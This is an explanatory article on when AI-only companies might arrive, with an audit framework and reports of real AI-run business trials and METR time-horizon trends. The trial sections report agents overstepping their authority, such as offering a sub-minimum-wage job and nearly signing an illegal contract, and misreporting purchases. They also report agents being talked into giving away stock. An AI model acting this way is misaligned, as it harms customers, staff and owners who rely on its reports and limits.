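# When AI-only firms might arrive, and how leaders can plan without knowing the date

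## What an AI-only firm is and why its date is disputed

An AI-only firm is a company that sells to outside customers without any human doing the work or making the operating decisions. People may still own it and sign where the law requires a human signature. The idea reached many chief executives in October 2025 through *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* (Lukic, Kataeva and colleagues, 2025), from the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). It describes an imaginary insurance executive who wakes to news of a new private insurer with no underwriters or claims adjusters. The new insurer charges far less than its rivals and settles claims in minutes. Within hours, the share price of the executive's company collapses.

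BCG wrote that no true AI-only firm existed yet and that it did not know whether such firms were five or 15 years away. Counted from publication, that means about 2030 or 2040. As of December 2026, more than a year of that time has passed.

Ten years is a wide gap for a company that has to decide now on hiring, software and leases. The gap exists partly because nobody knows how fast the technology will improve. It also exists partly because people use similar phrases for quite different firms, or confuse the date when AI could run a business with the date when such a business starts taking customers from others.

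### Agents, and agents that direct other agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, code and payment accounts. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) uses a marketing example to distinguish an agent from an ordinary chatbot. A chatbot drafts copy when a marketer asks for it, while an agent picks out likely customers, writes to each of them, studies the replies and changes its approach.

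A company would need far more than one agent doing this. BCG pictured a network of highly specialised agents led by a central agent, an "AI CEO". Lead agents would do much of what middle managers do now. They would pass work between teams, settle disagreements, and start or stop copies of an agent as the volume of work changes.

Suppose a customer of the imagined insurer reports a burst pipe. The lead agent opens a case and divides the work among specialist agents. One checks whether the policy covers water damage, another estimates the repair cost from photographs, and a third looks for signs of fraud. If their findings conflict, the lead agent can ask an evaluator agent to review the work or take a vote among several agents. BCG cited studies in which each method had some success. A payment agent then sends the money. In most companies that use agents, a person would handle the cases that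 the agents could not settle, but an AI-only firm has no person to do this.

### Three kinds of firm

The first step towards such a company is the AI-first firm, in which agents do core work under human direction. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) introduced it as the "frontier firm", and Microsoft has also called it "human-led and AI-operated". Microsoft expected companies to go through three phases: AI assists employees, then agents take on specific tasks as "digital colleagues", and finally agents run whole processes while people set the direction and check in as needed. One of its examples is Supergood, an advertising agency whose staff get strategic research from an AI platform, so not every brief needs a strategist.

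Even the frontier firm has no agreed date. BCG reported that Microsoft expected every organisation to start becoming one within five years. Microsoft had actually written that every organisation would be on the way in two to five years, but that the change would take decades to reach its full promise. Of the 9,037 leaders Microsoft surveyed, 844 already worked at a frontier firm by its criteria, though one of the five criteria was a belief that agents are key to getting a return on AI. In its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), Microsoft counted 15 times as many active agents in its office software as a year earlier, but still held humans accountable for what the agents did.

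In an AI-run business, AI makes most of the operating decisions, but people do physical work, approve large decisions or step in when the AI gets stuck. Based on Stanciuc's (2026) account in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, the three businesses that Skyfall AI bought and Steve-001 runs fit this description.

The example of an AI-only firm has to be an imaginary one, an insurer described by BCG. BCG expected even this firm to have human founders who would define its mission, sign documents and carry the legal duties of a company's leaders. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, similarly proposes an "A-corp", a type of company that humans would create and own but AIs would run.

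Some other labels suggest more autonomy than they describe. *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company* (Masad, 2026), published on the blog of the software company Replit, promotes an AI-first firm, in which people set direction and agents execute. In Bohnsack and de Wet's "autonomous business model", the owners set high-level goals and constraints, and AI handles most daily operation. This could be an AI-run business or an AI-only firm, depending on how often the owners intervene. Two people who predict "autonomous companies" for 2028 and 2038 may therefore disagree only about what the term means.

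### A test that an outsider could apply

A forecast about AI-only firms is of little use unless an outsider can tell whether it came true. Five conditions would be enough to decide that, and an auditor could check them using contracts, bank statements and system logs.

| Condition | What the auditor checks | What would also qualify without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | Sales to buyers with no tie to the owners | A team of agents that serves only its parent company |
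| Twelve months of trading | A full year of accounts, filings and renewals | A business that had one good quarter |
| No human labour | No employees, contractors or unpaid helpers doing the work that customers pay for | A firm with a tiny payroll and a large outsourced workforce |
| No human operating decisions | No person setting prices, approving refunds or choosing suppliers | A fully automated firm with a human manager |
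| Costs covered by sales | Revenue at least equal to all running costs over the year | An experiment that an investor keeps alive |

Dropping any one of these requirements brings the date forward, but by very different amounts. Without the requirement for outside customers, the date may already have passed for some kinds of work. In Microsoft's 2025 survey, 46% of leaders said their companies used agents to fully automate workflows or processes. Dropping the twelve-month rule makes less difference, perhaps a year for a simple business, though a shorter trial can miss tax filings, contract renewals and angry customers. For an insurer, twelve months is probably too short, because it collects premiums before it pays claims, and badly priced policies can look profitable for a while.

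The labour condition matters most, because a low headcount is easily mistaken for a lack of human work. Medvi, an American seller of weight-loss drugs, had $401 million in sales in 2025, according to Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales*. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, reported projected sales of $1.8 billion for 2026 and two full-time employees, the founder and his brother. That headcount leaves out the contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies Medvi also used, and the two other companies that handled the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. It is also unclear how much of the growth AI explains. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent Medvi a warning letter about misleading claims for its drugs, on a website that Medvi said belonged to a marketing affiliate.

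An AI-only firm can still rely on some human work, since otherwise sending a parcel would disqualify it. It is reasonable to count only the people who do the work that customers are paying for. A shop that uses human couriers could therefore be AI-only, but a telehealth company that relies on human doctors could not.

The condition on decisions is also imprecise. An owner who tells the firm once never to insure houses on flood plains is setting a limit, but one who approves a refund is making an operating decision. An owner who rewrites the instructions every morning is, in effect, making operating decisions too. Without this condition, the date would be earlier, because agents would only need to be able to do all the tasks while a manager made the decisions, which removes much of the difficulty.

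For the cost condition there is a ready-made formula. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, studied agents that could pay for their own operation. Their "Level 1" agent depends on a human sponsor for its accounts and computing. "Level 2" begins when the agent controls its own money and breaks even:

expected revenue ≥ AI model use + outside tools + cloud computing + transaction fees + failed attempts and retries

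For a whole firm, the formula would also have to include supplies, licences, insurance, tax and the value of any free help. For example, a hypothetical copywriting business sells $40,000 of work a month and spends $37,000 on the items already in the formula, so it seems to make $3,000. But if its founder also spends 100 unpaid hours a month repairing bad drafts, and that labour would cost $50 an hour to hire, the business really loses $2,000. If AI-only firms didn't have to cover their costs, their arrival date would depend mainly on how long somebody was willing to fund the losses.

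### Why three employees can do as much harm as none

The strict test is useful for settling bets, but an incumbent may be wrong to wait for a firm to pass it, since customers respond to price and service and seldom know how many people a supplier employs.

In an invented example, an established home insurer spends $20 of every $100 in premiums on staff. A new rival collects $100 million a year in premiums, spends $5 of every $100 on AI, and employs three people at a total cost of $600,000, or 60 cents per $100. If their other costs are equal, the rival can charge $14.40 less per $100. Getting rid of its last three employees would let it cut the price by only another 60 cents, so the established insurer would suffer nearly all the damage before the rival became AI-only. The three employees may even make the rival more dangerous, because they can sign contracts and answer to a regulator.

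Very small firms with large ambitions already exist. Swan AI, an Israeli start-up that sells AI sales agents, had three founders when it announced a target of $30 million in annual recurring revenue with more than 20 agents and no further hires (Bohnsack and de Wet). The target is weak evidence of what three people can manage, but there is firmer evidence at a smaller scale. The number of one-person businesses earning over $1 million a year more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to data from the payments company Stripe reported in The Peak's *Solopreneur businesses are on the rise*. Until 2022, the US Census Bureau assumed that any business above a certain revenue must have employees, and reclassified those that reported none (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026, *The age of the solopreneur*).

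Investors have also reacted to AI before the strict version of an AI-only firm has arrived. On February 9, 2026, US insurance stocks fell 3.9% after the comparison site Insurify launched an app that uses ChatGPT to compare car insurance rates. The broker Willis Towers Watson lost 12%, its worst day since November 2008, according to Hughes (2026), in *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears*. Trucking stocks fell three days later, after Algorhythm Holdings, a former karaoke company with a market value of $6 million, announced that its software helped customers handle 300% to 400% more freight without a matching rise in operations staff. An index of trucking stocks dropped 6.6% and the freight broker C.H. Robinson dropped 15%, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’*.

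The stock-market part of BCG's scene has more or less happened, twice in one week, without an AI-only firm. A lower share price doesn't mean a company has lost customers, and several analysts thought the trucking sell-off was overdone. But the six insurance brokers that Divine followed in *Stock Shock* were all still below their earlier prices on April 17, while the S&P 500 had risen 2.8%.

Going from three employees to none would matter more for the number of rivals, because three people can supervise only so many businesses. If a firm needs nobody, its owner can copy it for every niche that looks profitable. Regulators, and anyone worried about jobs or human control of the economy, have good reason to watch for the strict date, when firms need no employees. A company planning for competition should probably use the earlier date, when a rival with a handful of staff can undercut it.

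### Capability date, adoption lag and arrival date

Whichever kind of rival a leader has in mind, "when" can refer to two events. The capability date is when AI could do all the work of a given kind of firm reliably enough to run it. The adoption lag is the time from then until an AI-only firm competes at scale in an industry. Together they give the arrival date, which belongs to one industry only:

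arrival date = capability date + adoption lag

Insurance shows how long adoption can lag behind capability. Meyer Shields, an analyst at the investment bank Keefe, Bruyette & Woods, told Divine that direct sales probably account for less than 10% of US home insurance, perhaps 7% or 8%, about three decades after the internet made them possible. US insurers also face different rules in different states. Shields expects brokers to be somewhat more efficient in five years and otherwise much the same. Raphaël Vullierme, whose company helped a Spanish insurer offer quotes inside ChatGPT, expects that within ten years AI will be able to do everything involved in matching customers with cover. These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because Vullierme is talking mainly about capability and Shields about adoption.

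The home insurance figure is one analyst's rough estimate, and it measures how many people will buy without an agent. An AI-only insurer could reach the rest by selling through human brokers. Founders can also shorten the lag by applying for licences before the technology is ready, or by buying a company that already has customers.

BCG expected AI-only firms to appear first in digital industries such as software development, algorithmic trading and digital marketing, where little of the work is physical. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI becomes able to run both a marketing agency and a home insurer in 2029. If AI-only firms arrive one year later in marketing and 11 years later in insurance, the dates are 2030 and 2040, and both of BCG's numbers are right.

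### Ordinary risk and deep uncertainty

Careful definitions narrow the dispute but don't end it. With ordinary risk, the outcome is unknown but the odds are known, at least roughly. For example, a company that insures 100,000 drivers can't say which of them will crash next year, but its actuaries can use decades of records to estimate how many will and set a price based on that estimate.

The arrival of AI-only firms is closer to deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. One forecaster extends the trend in how long a task AI can complete, another starts from how slowly people change the way they buy insurance, and experts have no agreed way to combine the two. Nobody has a record of past AI-only firms to estimate the odds from. People also disagree about what would count as a good result. BCG itself asked whether society should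 want such firms at all, given that people could lose jobs and control over the economy.

BCG attached no odds to its two dates and did not forecast their midpoint, 2035. A company that prepared only for 2035 would be five years late if the earlier date proved right, and could have spent heavily five years too soon if the later one did.

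## Checking what AI-run businesses can do today

Since early 2025, several companies have given AI agents real money and a real business to run. None of these businesses would pass the five-condition test for an AI-only firm, but they are the most direct evidence of what AI can manage today.

The simplest of these AI-run businesses, a vending machine in an office, went from losing money to making it in under a year. A shop, a café and 15 online businesses have all lost money. A start-up that buys small digital businesses for its AI agents to run has reported a clear success with one of its first two.

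### Five questions for an audit

An auditor could find out whether an AI-run business could survive without people by asking five questions in order. News reports about these trials usually focus on the AI's funniest mistakes or on how little help it had, and neither is much use to a leader trying to judge this.

1. Who opened the accounts? Check the names on the bank account, the lease, the supplier contracts and the app-store listing. If a person passed the identity checks, the trial began after a step that the AI may not be able to take alone.
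2. Who approves spending? Ask for the spending limit and a list of the payments that a person approved or refused.
3. Who does the physical work? Count everybody's hours, including those of the sponsor's own staff.
4. Who steps in, and how often? Log each time a person corrected, restarted or rescued the agent, and how long it took.
5. Do sales cover AI usage, rent and wages? Subtract every cost from sales, including the costs that a sponsor pays.

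The answer to the fourth question determines how many businesses one person can supervise. If the agent running each business needs ten minutes of help five times a day, one person working an eight-hour day could supervise about nine businesses. If each agent needs ten minutes of help once a week, the same person could supervise more than 200. These figures are invented, but a leader could do the same calculation with a real log and see whether the number of businesses per person is rising from month to month.

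The fifth question is the easiest to fudge. A hypothetical shop sells $6,000 of goods a month, pays $3,000 for its stock and spends $1,200 on AI usage, so its owner can report a monthly profit of $1,800. But if the owner's parent company also pays $4,000 in rent and $7,000 in wages for the shop each month, the shop loses $9,200 a month.

### Vending machines

The best-known trial began in spring 2025 at the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, a start-up that gives AI agents businesses to run and studies what happens. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging platform Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that Andon's staff restocked the fridge and played the wholesaler.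 This first phase lasted a month, according to Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but its business lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and it gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

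Phase two used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and by December 2025 it had spread to New York and London. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* post (2025). Better models probably helped, but Anthropic credited much of the improvement to ordinary business discipline. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its prices higher and its delivery promises more realistic.

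Anthropic also tested something like the "AI CEO" that BCG imagined. It put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius to make it less generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash still approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspected that the shop made money despite its CEO. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots, which is a problem for any firm that expects one agent to catch another's errors. A third agent, which designed and ordered branded clothing, was more useful, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

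People remained closely involved. Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked every purchase. Staff also had to stop some bad decisions. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, offered a staff member $10 an hour to guard the fridge, less than California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee had been elected chief executive after somebody claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for him.

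Andon now regards the vending machine as a success. It reported that by the end of 2025 the best models could run one at a profit (technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a summary in Japanese). In June 2026 its co-founder Lukas Petersson said he doubted that humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He is probably right about choosing stock and setting prices, but it is less clear that the business would make money if it paid for its floor space and for the people who fill the fridge. Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which may explain some of the improvement.

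Anthropic found new testers at *The Wall Street Journal*, where reporters tried both the phase-one and phase-two versions of the agent. It had to order stock, set prices and make a profit, and the reporters quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). They talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, PYMNTS reports in *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

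Later agents seem harder to fool. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested an Andon purchasing agent called Vendo. One of them forged a letter on hotel notepaper, with the names of senior colleagues, to make a forbidden request look official. Vendo refused. But it couldn't handle the number of requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event (Lichtenberg). A real business has to keep track of many orders at once, so this may be the more serious weakness.

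### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon moved on to businesses with premises and employees. It signed a three-year lease for Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and picked the staff, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

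Five months later, $60,000 was left. An SFGate reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon found the shop empty, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). If the balance kept falling by an average of $8,000 a month, the money would run out around spring 2027, two years before the lease ends. Some of the $40,000 presumably went on opening the shop, so the monthly loss may now be smaller. But the true loss could be larger than the balance suggests. A store lead said the shop's backers would cover rent and operations for three years and that the staff were "not pushing sales", according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*.

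Accounts differ on how much of the shop Luna runs. *Fortune* described Andon's businesses as having no human decision-makers, while the SFGate reporter thought people still had to approve all of Luna's decisions. The best-documented case is the dismissal of an employee in August, which headlines described as Luna's first firing. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. Andon eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon reviewed this and carried it out (Stan). An auditor should record the case as a human intervention, even though Luna made the recommendation.

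The staff also do more than physical work. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna mistook an electrical cover fixed to the floor for a loose coaster and repeatedly asked him to remove it. He sometimes ignored its requests to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the shop unattended. He still called it a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility over time off (Slashdot).

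An AI agent called Mona, at first running on Google's Gemini, opened Andon's café in Stockholm in mid-April. It handled the setup impressively, arranging electricity and internet, obtaining a permit for outdoor seating, advertising for baristas and opening accounts with wholesalers (Landymore). Within two weeks the café had made more than $4,000 in sales, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. That included $952 from a customer who wanted to give away 300 coffees and $317 from a start-up that paid to have a pastry named after it. These two deals made up nearly a third of the total, and a café can't count on many more like them.

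Daily ordering went much less well. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes to replace the fresh ones in sandwiches, according to an Andon post quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days it missed the deadline for ordering bread. Hanna Petersson of Andon blamed the limit on how much text the model could consider at once. When an old order fell outside that limit, Mona had no memory of placing it (Landymore).

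By June the agent, Mona, was running on OpenAI's GPT 5.5. It now checked stock down to the box, but most of the menu was unavailable on the day a reporter visited, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff and arranged a 5 a.m. delivery to a locked door. A screen in the café showed that 18,486 kronor remained of the original 300,000 (about $28,000), a fall of almost 94% in under three months.

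The fall in cash may be larger than the actual loss. Much of the early spending went on one-time set-up costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026), which gave the original budget as a little over $21,000. The lease required a deposit of $13,000 (PYMNTS). If that came out of Mona's money and the landlord returns it, about half of the fall by June was not a loss.

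The café's November figures are harder to excuse, because set-up had ended long before. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days its AI usage cost at least as much as the café took in. If nine customers each spent $8, the café would take in $72. That would pay a $25-an-hour barista for less than three hours, before any spending on coffee, rent or AI, so cheaper AI alone would not make a café with so few customers profitable.

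### Businesses without premises

An online business avoids most of the physical work, so an AI agent should succeed more easily there. Skyfall AI, the San Francisco start-up behind Steve-001, began with a simulated business. In late 2025 it published Mini Amusement Parks, in which a player runs a theme park, much as in the computer game RollerCoaster Tycoon. Human players did several times better than the leading AI agents (Stanciuc). Skyfall then decided to buy real businesses. In July 2026 it said it would spend up to $1 million on a small one and try to double that business's revenue within six months.

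By November 9, Steve-001 had been running two digital businesses for over two months and a third for a week. The first business's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7%. The second's was 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it, and the third was too new to judge. The first business appears to have already beaten the July target.

It is too early to draw conclusions from this. Skyfall AI's press release gave no dollar amounts, and a small business can easily double its revenue. If revenue had been $500 a month, one new customer paying $640 would more than double it. Skyfall also measured the growth over a quarter, which may be longer than Steve-001 had been in charge. For the second business, it said that revenue had stabilised after five years of decline and that new customers were arriving. But a business shrinking at a hypothetical 20% a year would lose about 3.7% in two months, so a 3%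 drop would hardly be a change.

Skyfall's method of control is more informative than its early results. When an agent proposes an action, a "policy engine" compares it with an ordered list of rules, some set by the owner and some learned from experience. It looks at the type of decision, the amount of money and the effect on customers, then assigns one of four permission levels:

- run the action automatically
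- run it and notify the owner
- ask the owner for approval
- block it

In Skyfall's example, an owner lets the agents issue refunds of up to $30 but wants to approve anything larger. The owner might also ask to be notified whenever the agents change a price, and forbid them from deleting customer records.

Each decision stays linked to the rule it matched, which is useful to an auditor. The auditor could judge how independent the business is by the share of decisions that still need approval, and use a year of records to see whether that share is falling. A low share could also mean that the owner had set loose rules, so the auditor would need to look at the cost of mistakes too.

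A business run by several agents also needs rules about who is responsible, as one failure shows. During a routine website update, a growth agent told an engineering agent to put the new version online. The engineering agent handed the job back, and the two kept passing it between them. One of them didn't have the access needed to make the change. Steve-001 eventually rewrote its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes, which is encouraging. But human staff would probably have noticed the problem after two or three exchanges, and a similar loop in payments or customer complaints could do real harm before the system corrected itself.

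Bottleneck Labs gave its agent far more freedom but only 24 hours. In July 2026 it put Saul, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, in charge of GutCheck, a simple iPhone app. Saul had its own computer, an email address, $350 and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. It brought in no new revenue, and the app's user count rose from 61 to 66, according to Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*.

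Saul managed the app's code well but couldn't find a way to reach customers. It couldn't use its browser well enough to post on Reddit or the product-launch site Product Hunt, and login errors hampered its attempts to advertise with Apple and Meta. It sent a lot of unwanted email to people who had tested the app. It then ordered a campaign of 50 paid testers that gave them a reason to buy the product, so it was paying people to become customers. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and ended by making the app free. It also lost three hours when the web browser used up the computer's memory, and it never noticed the problem.

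Bottleneck reported in its headline that the agent lost $447, more than the $350 it started with. But the agent's balance fell by only $99.50, to $250.50, which is exactly what the tester campaign cost. The other $347.50 therefore can't have come out of the agent's money. It was most likely the cost of AI usage, which Bottleneck supplied without limit. The model read 320.7 million tokens, the small chunks of text in which providers measure usage, so $347.50 would come to about $1.08 per million. The right figure is $99.50 for the cash the agent spent and $447 for the cost of the experiment. The larger figure is better for comparing an AI-run business with a human one, since somebody has to pay for the AI.

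In the newest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon let the strongest public models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each start five businesses they had devised themselves. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments, but no human help. The businesses launched on November 30, 2026 and ran for 77 hours, and all 15 lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

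GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that did nothing would have won by this measure. Among the other businesses, Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Even a good human founder would often lose money in the first 77 hours, because founders have to pay for advertising before they have repeat customers. The trial is therefore better evidence that current agents can start a business and sell something within days than that they can't make a profit.

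### The audit applied

The table applies the five questions to each trial. "Unclear" means the published accounts don't give enough information to answer, which is a reason to be careful with a claim.

| Trial | Who opened the accounts | Who approved spending | Who did the physical work | Who stepped in | Did sales cover all costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic vending, phase one (Sonnet 3.7, one month) | Anthropic and Andon | Orders went through Andon | Andon staff | Staff pointed out errors | No |
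| Anthropic vending, phase two (Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, months) | Anthropic and Andon | A person checked each purchase | Anthropic and Andon staff | Staff, over legal and customer problems | Profitable in most weeks, but unclear for rent and wages |
| *Wall Street Journal* vending (phase-one and phase-two versions) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No, it gave away its stock |
| Andon Market (Sonnet 4.6, since April 2026) | Andon signed the lease and supplied the card | Disputed | Shop staff employed by Andon | Andon, including over the dismissal | No |
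| Andon café (Gemini, then GPT 5.5, since April 2026) | Andon supplied the money, and Mona opened supplier accounts | Mostly Mona | Baristas | An Andon employee nearby, rarely | No, and on many days not even AI usage |
| Steve-001 (three businesses, one week to over two months) | The previous owners, then Skyfall | The owner, above set limits | Little or none | The owner, how often is unclear | Unclear |
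| GutCheck (GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 hours) | Bottleneck Labs | Saul, up to $350 | None | Unclear | No, it had no new revenue |
| *Make Me a Million-Bench* (three models, 77 hours) | Andon supplied them | The agents, up to $1,000 each | None | Nobody, under the rules | No, in all 15 cases |

An AI-only firm must run without human help and cover all its costs from sales, and no business in the table has done both. The vending machine made money with a person checking every purchase, while the businesses that gave agents the most freedom lost money within days. This doesn't prove that human checks cause profits, because the vending business was also simpler and had captive customers.

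As the first column shows, a person or company supplied the bank account, lease or starting capital in every case where the reports make the source clear. Mona came closest to setting up a business by itself, but Andon had already given it a lease and a budget.

### Companies that claim to have no people

Claims about "zero-person" companies, such as those about Listen, Polsia and Cofounder 3, need the same audit. The phrase can describe a business that no longer has staff, software marketed as able to run one, or a company that sells this software. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

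An auditor should first find out whether the reported revenue belongs to the AI-run companies or to the platform that sells the tools to run them. Suppose a platform has 2,000 users who each pay $50 a month for agents to run a company, so it takes in $100,000 a month. If the users' companies together sell only $20,000 of goods and services a month, they lose at least $80,000 a month as a group, even if the platform is growing fast. For any firm that sells tools for running other firms, subscription income shows that people want to own an automated company, but it is weak evidence that those companies work.

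The next step is to ask for records that are hard to fake with a good demonstration. A year of bank statements would show payments to contractors and agencies as well as to staff. The support inbox would show who answers angry customers, and login records would show how often the founder goes in to fix things. If the owner can produce only a screenshot of revenue, a leader has no good reason to change their estimate of when AI-only firms will arrive.

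### How much weight the trials can bear

Andon ran or equipped five of the seven businesses and experiments described here, counting both phases of the Anthropic vending machine as one. A flaw in its software, or its choice of experiments, could therefore affect most of the evidence. The trials also lack a comparison group, such as a second café on a similar street with a human manager and the same budget. This matters because many new cafés with human managers lose money in their first year. The effect of switching from Gemini to GPT 5.5 is also hard to interpret, because the café's novelty was wearing off at the same time.

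Novelty can distort the results in either direction. Some people visit an AI-run shop only because of the AI, which increases its early sales. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name 13 days after the shop opened, said that novelty brings people in once and something else has to bring them back. Other customers come to trick the agent, which makes it look worse than it would with ordinary shoppers. But for an insurer or a bank, these customers are the more realistic test. Journalists wanted a free PlayStation and a good story, while professional fraudsters would have far more to gain and would keep trying for longer.

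Most of the people reporting the results also have something to sell. Andon has opened Pion, the platform it runs its businesses on, to outside users through a waiting list (Slashdot). Skyfall announced its results alongside a $2 million programme to acquire five more start-ups. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that Andon Market had no clear purpose except to market the company behind it. That may be too harsh, since Andon has been open about its failures, but entertaining failures also attract attention. The most trustworthy results are probably those that make the reporting company look bad, such as the café's takings, and those that an outsider could check against a bank statement.

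The strongest reason not to treat the losses as a limit is that most of the trials used models that their makers have since replaced, and the one with the latest models lasted just over three days. Poor results can quickly go out of date. In Vending-Bench, Andon's simulation of a year in the vending business, an early model tried to contact the FBI after deciding that someone had hacked its bank account. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline, and by the end of that year, about seven months later, models were making money with a real machine in an office (technews). This is only one case, in one of the simplest businesses, and a café may take much longer.

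A leader can get more relevant evidence by testing AI on the company's own work. Petersson suggests letting an AI run a "shadow copy" of a business alongside the real one to see where it fails (Lichtenberg). An insurer, for instance, could give agents the same claims that its staff handled last month and compare the decisions, without letting the agents send emails or pay anyone. This would not show how customers, suppliers and fraudsters behave once they know that an AI is making the decisions, so a shadow copy that does well should be followed by a small live trial, with a spending limit and a log of every time somebody has to step in.

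## Judging how far AI agents are from running a whole firm

Leaders can learn little from the trials of AI-run businesses about how quickly agents are improving. They need a measurement that researchers have repeated for years. The best-known one comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Scores on it have risen so steadily that people often use them to predict when AI will replace whole jobs or companies.

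The measure gives a rough idea of when agents might succeed about half the time at a month or a year of software work. It can't support predictions of when AI-only firms will arrive, because such a firm needs agents that succeed far more often, and at much more than software.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR introduced the idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals first attempt each task as fast as they can, and METR averages the times of those who succeed to get the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it relies mainly on experts' estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for attempts that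 scored well by cheating.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^s)

Here s is the steepness of the curve, or how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent has a four-hour horizon and s is 1, its chance of completing a task is 80% for a one-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task.

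*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had to add longer tasks to measure horizons this long, because it considered results above 16 hours unreliable with its old tasks.

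A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 27 hours. BCG confused the two when it wrote that models could work autonomously for "just over an hour" in spring 2025 and for "more than 30 hours" by September. The first figure was a measured time horizon, but the second was a developer's statement of how long its model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had kept working. GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, so the measured horizon had roughly doubled, whereas BCG's comparison implied almost thirtyfold growth.

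How long an agent works is a poor guide to its ability. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, and an agent stuck in a loop can run for days and achieve nothing.

### Extending the trend to a month and a year

A working year of 2,000 hours is about 167 hours a month. A 167-hour horizon is 6.2 times today's 27 hours, or about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach it nine and a half months after November 2026, in about September 2027. At the same rate, they would reach a 2,000-hour horizon after 6.2 doublings, in about October 2028.

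The recent pace may not last. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If growth returned to that rate, the horizon would reach a working month in mid-2028 and a working year in mid-2030.

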